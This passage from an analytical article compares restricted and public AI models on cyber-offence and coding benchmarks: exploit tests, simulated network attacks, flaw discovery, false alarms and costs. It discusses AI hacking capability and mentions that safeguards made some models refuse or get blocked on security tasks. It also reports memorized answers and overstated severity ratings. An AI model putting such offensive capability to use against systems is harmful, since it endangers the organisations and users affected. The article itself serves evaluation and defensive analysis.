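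Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 4.6, which had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts before Anthropic turned the task into a formal test. However, almost every successful run used the same two flaws, even when it started from a different crash. The 250 trials are therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview could reliably recognise and use those two flaws, but much weaker evidence about how it would do on a flaw chosen at random.

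Anthropic then repeated the test without the two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the other models, and across both versions of the test it used four different flaws to run its own code. Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better once the two best flaws were removed. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic thinks Sonnet had recognised them as the best candidates, failed to exploit them and spent less time on flaws it could have used.

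The Firefox test covered only the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. It left out the process sandbox that separates the engine from the rest of the computer, so even a full score doesn't mean a model could take over a Firefox user's machine. Anthropic's June system card again reported a large gap on tests such as exploit development. As quoted by Epoch AI, it described Mythos 5 as far ahead of the public Opus 4.8 but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview.

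A score in dollars can depend on a few flaws in the same way. Cheng and colleagues describe a test with 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money. The models had up to eight attempts to find a flaw in each contract and steal from it in a simulation. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. It led mostly because it was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, so one or two valuable contracts could account for much of the lead.

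### Attacks on simulated networks

An exploit for one program is usually only part of an attack. AISI therefore tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to break into one machine after another to reach a goal. Mythos Preview's newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, and in 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. According to Epoch AI, every other model had failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower.

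Ten attempts are too few to rank two models that are close. Suppose one model completes a range 3 times out of 10 and another completes it twice. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 10 is about 11% to 60% with the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples. (The more cautious exact method gives the 7% to 65% mentioned earlier.) For 2 out of 10, the Wilson interval is about 6% to 51%. The two intervals mostly overlap, so the second model could easily be as good as the first or considerably better.

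Distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 20% would usually take about 290 attempts with each model. That would be very expensive when a single attempt can use 100 million tokens.

Even 3 successes against 0 is weak evidence on its own. If two equally good models made 10 attempts each and succeeded 3 times in total, all three successes would come from the same model about 21% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence because several other models also failed every time. It also shows that at least one model could finish the range.

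Counting steps gives more information than counting completed attacks, which records the same failure for a model that gets through 25 of 32 steps and one that stops after 3. Epoch AI therefore used the average number of steps completed when it combined AISI's results with those of other tests. It had to leave out Cooling Tower for the released Mythos Preview because AISI hadn't reported that average.

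These exercises are also easier than attacks on well-defended organisations. In Anthropic's April system card, an outside tester reported that Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The tester's networks had no active defences and little monitoring. Models have done worse against hardened targets. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on such targets by itself. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra consistently exploited serious flaws but had no success against fully hardened targets.

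### Why early comparisons disagreed

In the spring, some commentators argued that the restricted Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling. Epoch AI found two reasons why the published scores gave that impression.

Several tests had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, is the clearest case. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles Anthropic used, in all ten attempts.

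CyberGym was also close to saturation, although its scores looked lower. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of its flaws are described too vaguely to identify, which would limit scores to about 95%, and suspected that the true ceiling was lower. In April, Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. It later raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which cut the gap from 16 points to 9 without any change in which models people could use.

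By June the leading scores were even closer. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported CyberGym scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 1.8-point lead over Mythos 5 could easily be chance, even with 1,507 tasks. OpenAI's restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, beat the public GPT-5.5 by only 3.8 points on CyberGym, but by almost 14 points on ExploitGym (39.5% to 25.95%).

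The other reason was confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some outside testers had an early checkpoint, which did about as well as GPT-5.5 on security work. Anthropic gave its partners a later, much stronger checkpoint on 7 April. People who compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint were right that the two were close, but partners already had the stronger one. After AISI had tested the later checkpoint and the harder exploit tests were out, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

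That conclusion is probably right, but ExploitGym supports it less strongly than ExploitBench does. GPT-5.5 was only 37 tasks behind on ExploitGym's main count and 16 behind when any flaw counted. The gap is clearest in tests with the defences on.

The choice of harness also affected the results. On ExploitBench, reminders increased the number of flaws for which GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the sandbox from 13 to 22 but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8, reversing their ranking. Gemini also had far more technical failures during the runs with reminders. With OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 reached this stage on 20 flaws, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $51 to $10. Results from the developer's own harness are probably a better guide to what a customer or an attacker could do, while a common harness is fairer for comparing the models themselves.

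It can even be unclear whether two laboratories used the same tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the company's CyScenarioBench as a set of attacks with several stages. The score is the share of runs in which the model completes the whole attack. In June, Epoch AI wrote that Irregular had confirmed that scores from different laboratories were comparable. That is hard to reconcile with the November footnote in which Anthropic described each laboratory's tasks as unique.

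Both statements could be true if Irregular changed the test between June and November, or if it gave each laboratory different tasks of similar difficulty.

Comparisons within one announcement are safer. In June, Anthropic reported 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for the public Opus 4.8. In November, it reported 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The restricted model's lead over the latest Opus model therefore fell from about 20 points to 9, and the odds ratio fell from 2.9 to 1.5. This suggests that the gap between the underlying Mythos and Opus models narrowed, as long as the tasks were similar and safeguards didn't lower the score for Opus 4.8.

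### OpenAI's restricted models and the Linux kernel

Reported ExploitGym scores for the same OpenAI model also differ over time. GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks (13.4%) in Wang and colleagues' test. In June, OpenAI reported a score of 25.95% for the same model, according to TestingCatalog (2026). OpenAI's test presumably used a different setup, with more time or a better harness.

OpenAI's test setup may have changed again by November, when the company reported 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5% in June. A change in the test is a more likely explanation for these scores than OpenAI's restricted models getting worse over the summer and then suddenly improving, so the June and November scores shouldn't go on the same chart.

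The November gap depends most on the score for GPT-6 Astra, which The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, citing The Verge, reports as 42.4%. If that is right, the restricted model led Astra, its public counterpart, by 6.1 points, much less than the 16.4 points between the two generations of restricted models. Astra would also have scored about 10 points higher than the older restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

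The 6.1-point gap is probably real, but the estimate is not very precise. If OpenAI ran each of the 898 tasks once with each model, and the results were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1.5 to 10.7 points.

Astra's score probably doesn't reflect what the public can get, either. IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* reports that Astra refused every task in RemoteExploitBench, another OpenAI exploit test, even with the access level for approved defenders. A model that refused so often couldn't have scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, so OpenAI presumably ran it there with fewer safeguards. If so, the 6.1-point gap is mostly a difference between the models themselves, and the gap between the versions users can access is much larger.

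Models may also be approaching the highest possible score on ExploitGym. If only 65% of its tasks are solvable and OpenAI used the full set, GPT-6 Cyber has solved about three quarters of the solvable ones, compared with 27% for Mythos Preview in May. Later restricted models could then be much better than public ones without scoring much further ahead of them on this test.

OpenAI has also compared its models on a far larger set of Linux kernel flaws. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The exploits let a user with limited rights on a machine gain more. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers, along with proposed repairs.

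The ratio of 948 to 166, about 5.7, reflects a difference in model generation as well as the gap between the restricted and public tiers, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a public model from the previous generation. It combines the improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, which public users of Astra share at least in part, with whatever OpenAI added when it trained GPT-6 Cyber for security work. Refusals by Sol may also account for some of it. Running Astra through the same system with its safeguards reduced would separate the effect of the generation from that of the tier. On ExploitGym, the generation seems to have mattered more, and the same may be true of the kernel.

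Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws exploited in the campaign were previously unknown. The other 360 were already known, and exploiting known flaws is the skill that ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure. Exploiting the 588 required finding them first, and a lead in exploit development doesn't guarantee an equally large lead in finding flaws.

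## Measuring the difference in finding unknown flaws

A search for unknown flaws has no answer key, unlike an exploit test. Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so if a model reports 20, those could be most of them or a small fraction. The number also depends on the search's budget, and some of the 20 may not be real flaws.

If two models search the same program separately, the overlap between their results helps estimate each model's recall, the share of the existing flaws that it finds, even when the total number of flaws is unknown. Suppose a public model finds 40 real flaws, and the restricted model finds 30 of them along with some others. The restricted model's recall is then about 75%. This estimate tends to be too high, because both models find the easy flaws, but it is still more informative than comparing totals from different programs.

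### The rise in published flaws

Epoch AI looked for an effect of the new models in the public CVE catalogue by counting flaws of high or critical severity at 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Mozilla and the Linux project. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. A later update, *Disclosed CVEs*, put the June count at more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before the announcement.

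Funding to search for flaws became available at the same time as the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme paid for more. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, $100 million would pay for finding 20,000 such flaws. If an older model could have found flaws at a similar cost, the spending alone might explain the surge in discoveries.

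The list of organisations doesn't help separate the two causes. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco are on it, but they were also Glasswing launch partners, so they got the new model and the credits together. Anthropic could have separated the causes by giving some partners the same credits for Opus 4.6.

April's rise is also hard to interpret because flaws usually enter the catalogue some time after their discovery. Part of the rise probably came from searches before 7 April. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview by then, but other people were searching with public models. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, and the CVE counts don't support a stronger conclusion.

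### What Glasswing partners, curl and Firefox found

The companies with early access were mostly impressed. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that it found 271 flaws in Firefox. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems) in under three weeks. The company and Cloudflare both noted that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Amazon Web Services said the model was better than previous ones and had helped even in some of the company's best-tested environments.

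These reports are good evidence that the model was useful, but weaker evidence of a gap. Palo Alto Networks also praised OpenAI's models, and Anthropic had given all of these companies free credits. Flyingpenguin's critical *Mythos Glasswing board brief* (2026) points to another launch partner, Cisco, which ran six frontier models over 1.8 billion lines of code. According to the brief, Cisco showed that its results didn't depend on Mythos. That could be true even if Mythos was the best of the six, since the other five together might have found most of the same flaws.

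Mythos Preview did much less well on curl, a widely used data-transfer library whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world. It found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Other AI scanners had already searched the code, and Epoch AI took the result as a sign that they had found everything Mythos Preview would have found.

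That is plausible, but years of human audits may also have left little for any tool to find. Running Mythos Preview and the older scanners on a version of curl from before the AI searches would show how many of the same flaws each finds.

Firefox had been through several rounds of AI searches, but newer models kept finding flaws. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also identified 30 known Firefox issues that were more serious than people had thought, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* (2026). When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said it had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results on Firefox. He added that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, according to Help Net Security. Mythos 5.2 therefore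 did better on a harder search, unless Mozilla also gave it a larger budget or more new code to search.

A model can find flaws that others missed without being better overall. The security firm Echo tested Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol (through OpenAI's vetted-access programme) and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on three software packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that the models flagged 121 possible issues in total and that all three flagged only one of them.

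Mythos 5.1 produced 25 findings that passed Echo's automated checks, compared with nine for GLM-5.3 and eight for Sol. But Sol accounted for six of the seven passes on one package, and on another GLM-5.3 found six validated issues that the other two missed. Any of the three models would probably have found something new even if Echo had run it last. Some of the differences between them may be due to chance, because Echo ran each model only once.

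Anthropic made a similar claim for Mythos 5.2. It said every other frontier model tested by an unnamed security firm missed one in six of the bugs Mythos found. To judge the size of the lead, readers would also need to know how many bugs the other models found that Mythos missed.

### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased in April. flyingpenguin reports that all eight open-weight models it tested detected the showcased flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* makes a similar claim. If cheap public models can find what Mythos Preview found, restricting Mythos Preview does little to stop attackers from finding flaws.

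The strength of AISLE's claim depends on what AISLE gave its models. Epoch AI describes them as recognising the flaws, which is what a model does when someone shows it the faulty code. Finding that code among an operating system's millions of lines is a different task.

An experiment by Anthropic gives an idea of how much a hint can help. Its researchers collected 21 old logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks one of its own rules, from four open-source projects and asked Mythos 5 to review the unrepaired source code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model found 11 of the 21 from the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow. When the model instead tried to prove informally that the code was correct, the hint raised its score from 8 to all 21, so the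 test with that hint could not have distinguished Mythos 5 from a better model.

swelljoe's *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a programmer's independent benchmark, keeps the two tasks apart. It uses nine flaws that Mythos had found and that are probably too recent to be in any tested model's training data. Before adding a flaw, swelljoe checked that Opus 4.7, a public model, could identify it when pointed straight at it. The models under test then have to find it without help. Every flaw in the set is therefore one that a public model can recognise, and only the search can reveal a gap.

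Testing a model only on faulty code also fails to measure how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags 1% of the sound functions would produce about 100 false alarms along with the one correct report. It would still get a perfect score on a test that used only the faulty function.

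A cheap model could still read every function in turn, and Epoch AI notes that many defenders can often search in parallel. Whether this would work depends mostly on the number of false alarms. AISLE's claim is therefore decent evidence that recognising these flaws doesn't require a restricted model, but it doesn't show that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview in the search.

Outsiders' attempts to reproduce the flaws were also limited to the few that Anthropic had chosen to publish. Vidoc Security points out that over 99% of Anthropic's reported findings were still secret in April. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) went further, reporting that some open-source models were already finding bugs at a similar level to Mythos. Echo's later test gives this some support. GLM-5.3 found real-looking flaws that Mythos 5.1 missed, but far fewer of GLM-5.3's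 findings passed the checks.

### Tests that give every model the same code

One way to compare models on the same programs is Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that automatically looks for bugs in open-source software. Anthropic runs its models on roughly a thousand of the code repositories OSS-Fuzz covers and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. The model has to find a flaw before it can cause a crash.

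Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80% of runs, Mythos Preview in 76.7%, and the public Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. The higher levels of the scale depend more on exploit skill, and Anthropic has since renamed the test the Binary Exploitation Benchmark, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The share of runs with any crash is therefore the better measure of discovery, although an attacker can't use every crash.

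CVE Rediscovery comes closer to measuring only the ability to find flaws. Anthropic counted how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities each model found again. Mythos 5.2 found about 1,639 (89.6%), Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found about 1,487 (81.3%), and Mythos 5.1 found about 1,432 (78.3%).

With so many flaws to find, chance has little effect on the scores. Assuming each model had one try at each flaw, the 95% interval for Mythos 5.2's 8.3-point lead over Opus 5.5 is about 6 to 10.6 points. Opus 5.5's 3-point lead over the restricted Mythos 5.1 is less certain, with an interval of about 0.4 to 5.6 points. Anthropic ran each model at its highest effort setting, so the models may have used different amounts of computation to search for the same flaws.

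OpenAI's web penetration test measures recall, the share of a website's flaws that a model finds. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and GPT-6 Astra found 32.0%. According to Business Today, the 40.3% came from black-box testing, in which the model probes the site from outside without its source code. The test would need roughly 260 flaws for the 95% interval around the 8.3-point lead to exclude zero. With only 100 flaws, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. Astra may also have missed some flaws because it refused the task.

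The table compares the gap on these tests with the gap for the same two models on a test of exploits or complete attacks.

| Models | Discovery test | Scores | Odds ratio, discovery | Odds ratio, attack or exploit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 | OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 80.0% and 61.5% | 2.5 | 2.9 (CyScenarioBench) |
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 without safeguards | CVE Rediscovery | 89.6% and 81.3% | 2.0 | 1.5 (CyScenarioBench) |
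| GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra | Web testing, recall | 40.3% and 32.0% | 1.4 | 1.3 (ExploitGym) |

For these pairs, the gap in discovery is about as large as the gap in attacks. This is somewhat surprising, because Epoch AI found clear evidence of a lead in exploit development but only mixed evidence of one in discovery. However, Epoch AI was writing about Mythos Preview in the spring, and the table doesn't include the pair of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. That pair's odds ratio on ExploitGym was 12.5, so its gap in discovery could still have been much smaller than its gap in exploits.

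### Whether the models remember the answers

A published flaw and its fix may be in a model's training data. A model that has memorized the flaw can then report it with little searching. Anthropic checked for this in its experiment with the 21 logic bugs by asking each model about them without showing it any code. It also asked about made-up bugs to detect false claims of recall.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, two older public models, recalled none of the 21 bugs. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed after that, according to Help Net Security. There were nine bugs that no model recalled, and these are the fairest test of a model's ability to find bugs by searching.

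| Bugs found from the code alone | All 21 | The 9 that no model recalled | The other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Memory seems to explain little of Mythos 5.2's lead over Opus 4.5, which is 50 points on the 12 bugs that at least one model recalled and 44 points on the other nine. Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the 12 and 56% of the nine, while Opus 4.5 found 33% and 11%. Memory may have helped Mythos 5.2 on the 12, but Opus 4.5 also did better on them without having recalled any, so they are probably easier as well. Nine bugs are too few to be sure that memory matters little, and a model may still recognise the code of a bug it couldn't name when asked.

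These models are also about a year apart, so the gap between them is mainly generational. But the pattern by date applies to other tests too. For example, CVE Rediscovery contains only published flaws, and recent models may remember many of the older ones.

Memorized flaws could make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have both memorized the same half of the flaws in CVE Rediscovery and always find those. To reach their overall scores, they would have to find 79.2% and 62.6% of the other half, a gap of 16.6 points instead of 8.3. If Mythos 5.2 had training data from later months than Opus 5.5, memorization could instead account for part of its lead. Separate scores for flaws published after both models' training data ends would show the gap without this effect.

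The same problem affects the FreeBSD flaw. flyingpenguin argues that Mythos Preview may have remembered the flaw, because developers had fixed the same shared code elsewhere in 2007 and that fix was in the training data. Noticing that FreeBSD had never applied the fix would still be useful to a defender. But if memory helped Mythos Preview, it probably helped the eight open-weight models too, and the case is then weak evidence of how well any of them can search for flaws.

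### What the same money buys

According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, Glasswing members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview after their credits ran out. flyingpenguin calculated that this was five times the price of the public Opus model. A fair comparison would therefore give the public model five tries for each one the restricted model gets.

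Suppose that a run with the restricted model costs five times as much as a run with the public model, and that the public model finds a certain flaw in 10% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five public runs finds the flaw is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A restricted model that finds it in 40% of its runs has four times the public model's success rate, but is slightly less likely to find the flaw for the same money.

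Runs are often not independent. A model that makes a mistake about how a piece of code works may repeat it in every run. The three public models in the next table each find 10% of flaws on average in one run.

| How the 10% arises | 1 run | 5 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw has a 10% chance in each run | 10% | 41% | 99% |
| Half of the flaws have a 20% chance, the other half none | 10% | 34% | 50% |
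| A tenth of the flaws turn up every time, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A single success rate can't distinguish these cases, so testers need to run the public model several times on each flaw and report how many new ones each run adds. Repetition worked well on the hacking puzzles in Cybench. AI World reports that Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them within 30 tries, while Mythos solved them on the first. Thirty tries, each at a fifth of the price of a Mythos run, cost six times as much as one Mythos run, although most puzzles presumably took fewer. But on ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from more time after the first half hour.

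Echo's comparison shows how much prices can matter in a real search. Its three hunts cost about $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, or about $12, $3.75 and $2.40 per finding that passed the automated checks. For the price of the Mythos hunts, Echo could have repeated the GLM-5.3 hunts more than a dozen times. Whether that would have produced more than Mythos's 25 findings depends on how often GLM-5.3 would have found the same flaws again. Echo noted that the costs reflected its own access terms.

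Mythos 5.2 now costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the same as the public Fable 5.2 and less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview. The fivefold example therefore reflects spring prices better than autumn prices.

### False positives and the people who check them

Maintainers have to read every report, including the wrong ones. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. Cloudflare and curl's maintainers had both noticed the lower number of false alarms, although curl's maintainers still received four. Skill at writing exploits helps a model avoid false alarms, because a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

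The available figures don't establish how large this advantage is. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726, or 90.8%, to be real, according to Help Net Security. Echo, which compiled the figures, warned that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample. If none of the unreviewed flaws were real, the rate across all 23,019 would be 7.5%. The true rate is probably much higher, but nobody can calculate it from a selection of the best candidates.

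The model's severity ratings were less accurate. Of the 27 published flaws with CVE numbers, Mythos Preview rated eight as critical, and independent scorers and maintainers agreed on only one. It overstated the severity of 13 flaws and understated one. For example, it reported a critical flaw in Temporal Server that would let an attacker control other users' workflows. The maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model can't easily learn about such requirements from source code. Mythos Preview may still judge severity better than earlier models, but a team that sorted its reports by these ratings would often have started with the wrong ones.

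Duplicates also take up time, because someone has to identify them even when the flaws they describe are real. By November, Anthropic's public ledger of findings had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck therefore questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were real, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

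Checking reports can easily cost more than searching for flaws. Suppose an engineer's time to check a report costs $500, the restricted model costs $50 per report and is right 90% of the time, and the public model costs $10 per report and is right half the time. Each real flaw then costs $550 divided by 0.9, or about $611, with the restricted model, and $510 divided by 0.5, or $1,020, with the public model. The public model costs a fifth as much to run but about two thirds more for each real flaw.

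Reviewers are also scarce. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). A team that can check 100 reports a month gets 90 real flaws from a model that is right 90% of the time and 50 from one that is right half the time, even if either model could produce many more reports.

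These rates depend on the code as well as the model. In November, Stenberg said he had received 45 reports about curl through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Curl probably has few flaws left to find, so a larger share of the reports about it will be wrong. To measure the gap in false positives, reviewers would have to check random samples of both models' reports on the same programs, without knowing which model wrote each report.

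## Measuring the difference in software engineering

Anthropic's April system card gives some idea of what ordinary programmers missed when the company restricted Mythos Preview. The scores for GPT-5.4, OpenAI's public model at the time, come from published results.

| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Difference in points | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | not given |
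| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 57.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | not given |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 59.0% | 27.1% | 31.9 | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0% | 65.4% | 16.6 | 75.1% |

The SWE-bench benchmarks use real problems from open-source projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. Verified has 500 problems that human engineers judged solvable. Pro has 731 problems, which come from actively maintained projects and need larger fixes, usually across several files. Multilingual covers nine programming languages, and Multimodal adds screenshots and design sketches. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that the model carries out by typing commands in a terminal.

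In percentage points, the gap on Pro is almost twice the gap on Verified, but the odds ratios are similar (3.1 and 3.7). Mythos Preview's lead over the best public model, GPT-5.4, was smaller than its lead over Opus 4.6. It led GPT-5.4 by 20 points on Pro and 7 on Terminal-Bench, although OpenAI used its own specialised harness for GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench score.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

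In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

That share of the 138 problems is 82, or about 16% of the full set. If a model could pass the faulty tests only by remembering the answers, a model that didn't remember them could score at most about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed about 30 problems per run and must have passed at least 50 of the 82. It may have passed some of them without remembering the original repair, since a test that is too strict can still accept a solution that happens to resemble the original. Remembering the repair would also help.

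Opus 4.6 failed about 65 more problems than Mythos Preview. In principle, all of those could be among the 82 faulty problems, in which case the 13-point gap would be weak evidence of which model is better at repairing programs.

Anthropic checked how much of the gap came from memorization. A Claude-based auditor compared each model's repair with the original repair and estimated the probability that the model had memorized it. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any of the compared models was suspected of memorization, which was 8% to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so it was still at least 9.6 points on Verified and 20.9 on Pro.

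This is decent evidence that memorization doesn't explain most of the lead. However, the auditor can only catch repairs that look copied, and the check leaves in problems whose tests are faulty for other reasons. The Pro result is therefore probably better evidence of a gap in April, because on Pro Opus 4.6 was further from the maximum score and the lead was larger to begin with.

Pro has since become less useful. Anthropic reported Pro scores of 80% for Fable 5 and 81.2% for Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer and harder test, the same models scored 42.0% and 55.8%. Fable 5.1 was evidently much better at some kinds of engineering, but its Pro score barely rose. Many of the Pro problems that models still fail may be faulty or unusually hard.

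Faulty tests can also hide a model's lead. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch so that models can't have memorized the answers. When Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on it, it found that the model had sometimes done more than the task required, such as checking for invalid inputs, and failed because the hidden tests expected one particular solution. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, but if it is right, a more careful model can score lower than a less careful one.

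Time limits had a similar effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A model that thinks longer or runs on slower servers gets less done before time runs out. Anthropic repeated the test with several tasks corrected and a four-hour limit, about four times the original. Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 68.3% in the standard setup to 75.3%. The gap between them grew from about 14 points to about 17. Anthropic didn't give a score for Opus 4.6 with the longer limit.

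### Time horizons

METR, one of the outside testers of Anthropic's models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then estimates the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so its true horizon could be shorter than Opus 4.6's or more than four times as long. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it tested an early version of Mythos Preview. These figures therefore don't establish a difference between the two models, but they aren't evidence against one either.

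### Restricted and public models with the same weights

Since each Fable model has the same weights as its Mythos counterpart, any difference in their programming performance must come from safeguards or chance. The table combines results from Anthropic's June and September system cards and the November comparison.

| Test | Models | Mythos | Fable | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Version 5 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
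| SWE-bench Pro | Version 5 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Version 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Version 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Version 5.2 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 |

On both SWE-bench tests the gap has almost disappeared, and Fable 5 also scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview had in April.

The gap is larger on two of the three Terminal-Bench tests. On version 2.1, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 20.9% of its attempts, and the older Opus 4.8 finished them. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% when it did the whole test itself. Mythos 5 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only 1.6 points higher, so the public version lacked more than two thirds of the improvement over the older model.

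The 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is less certain. Anthropic reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each model, so if the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 10 points. Some of the gap is plausibly real, because the 66 tasks include some in computational biology, which Fable's classifiers often block.

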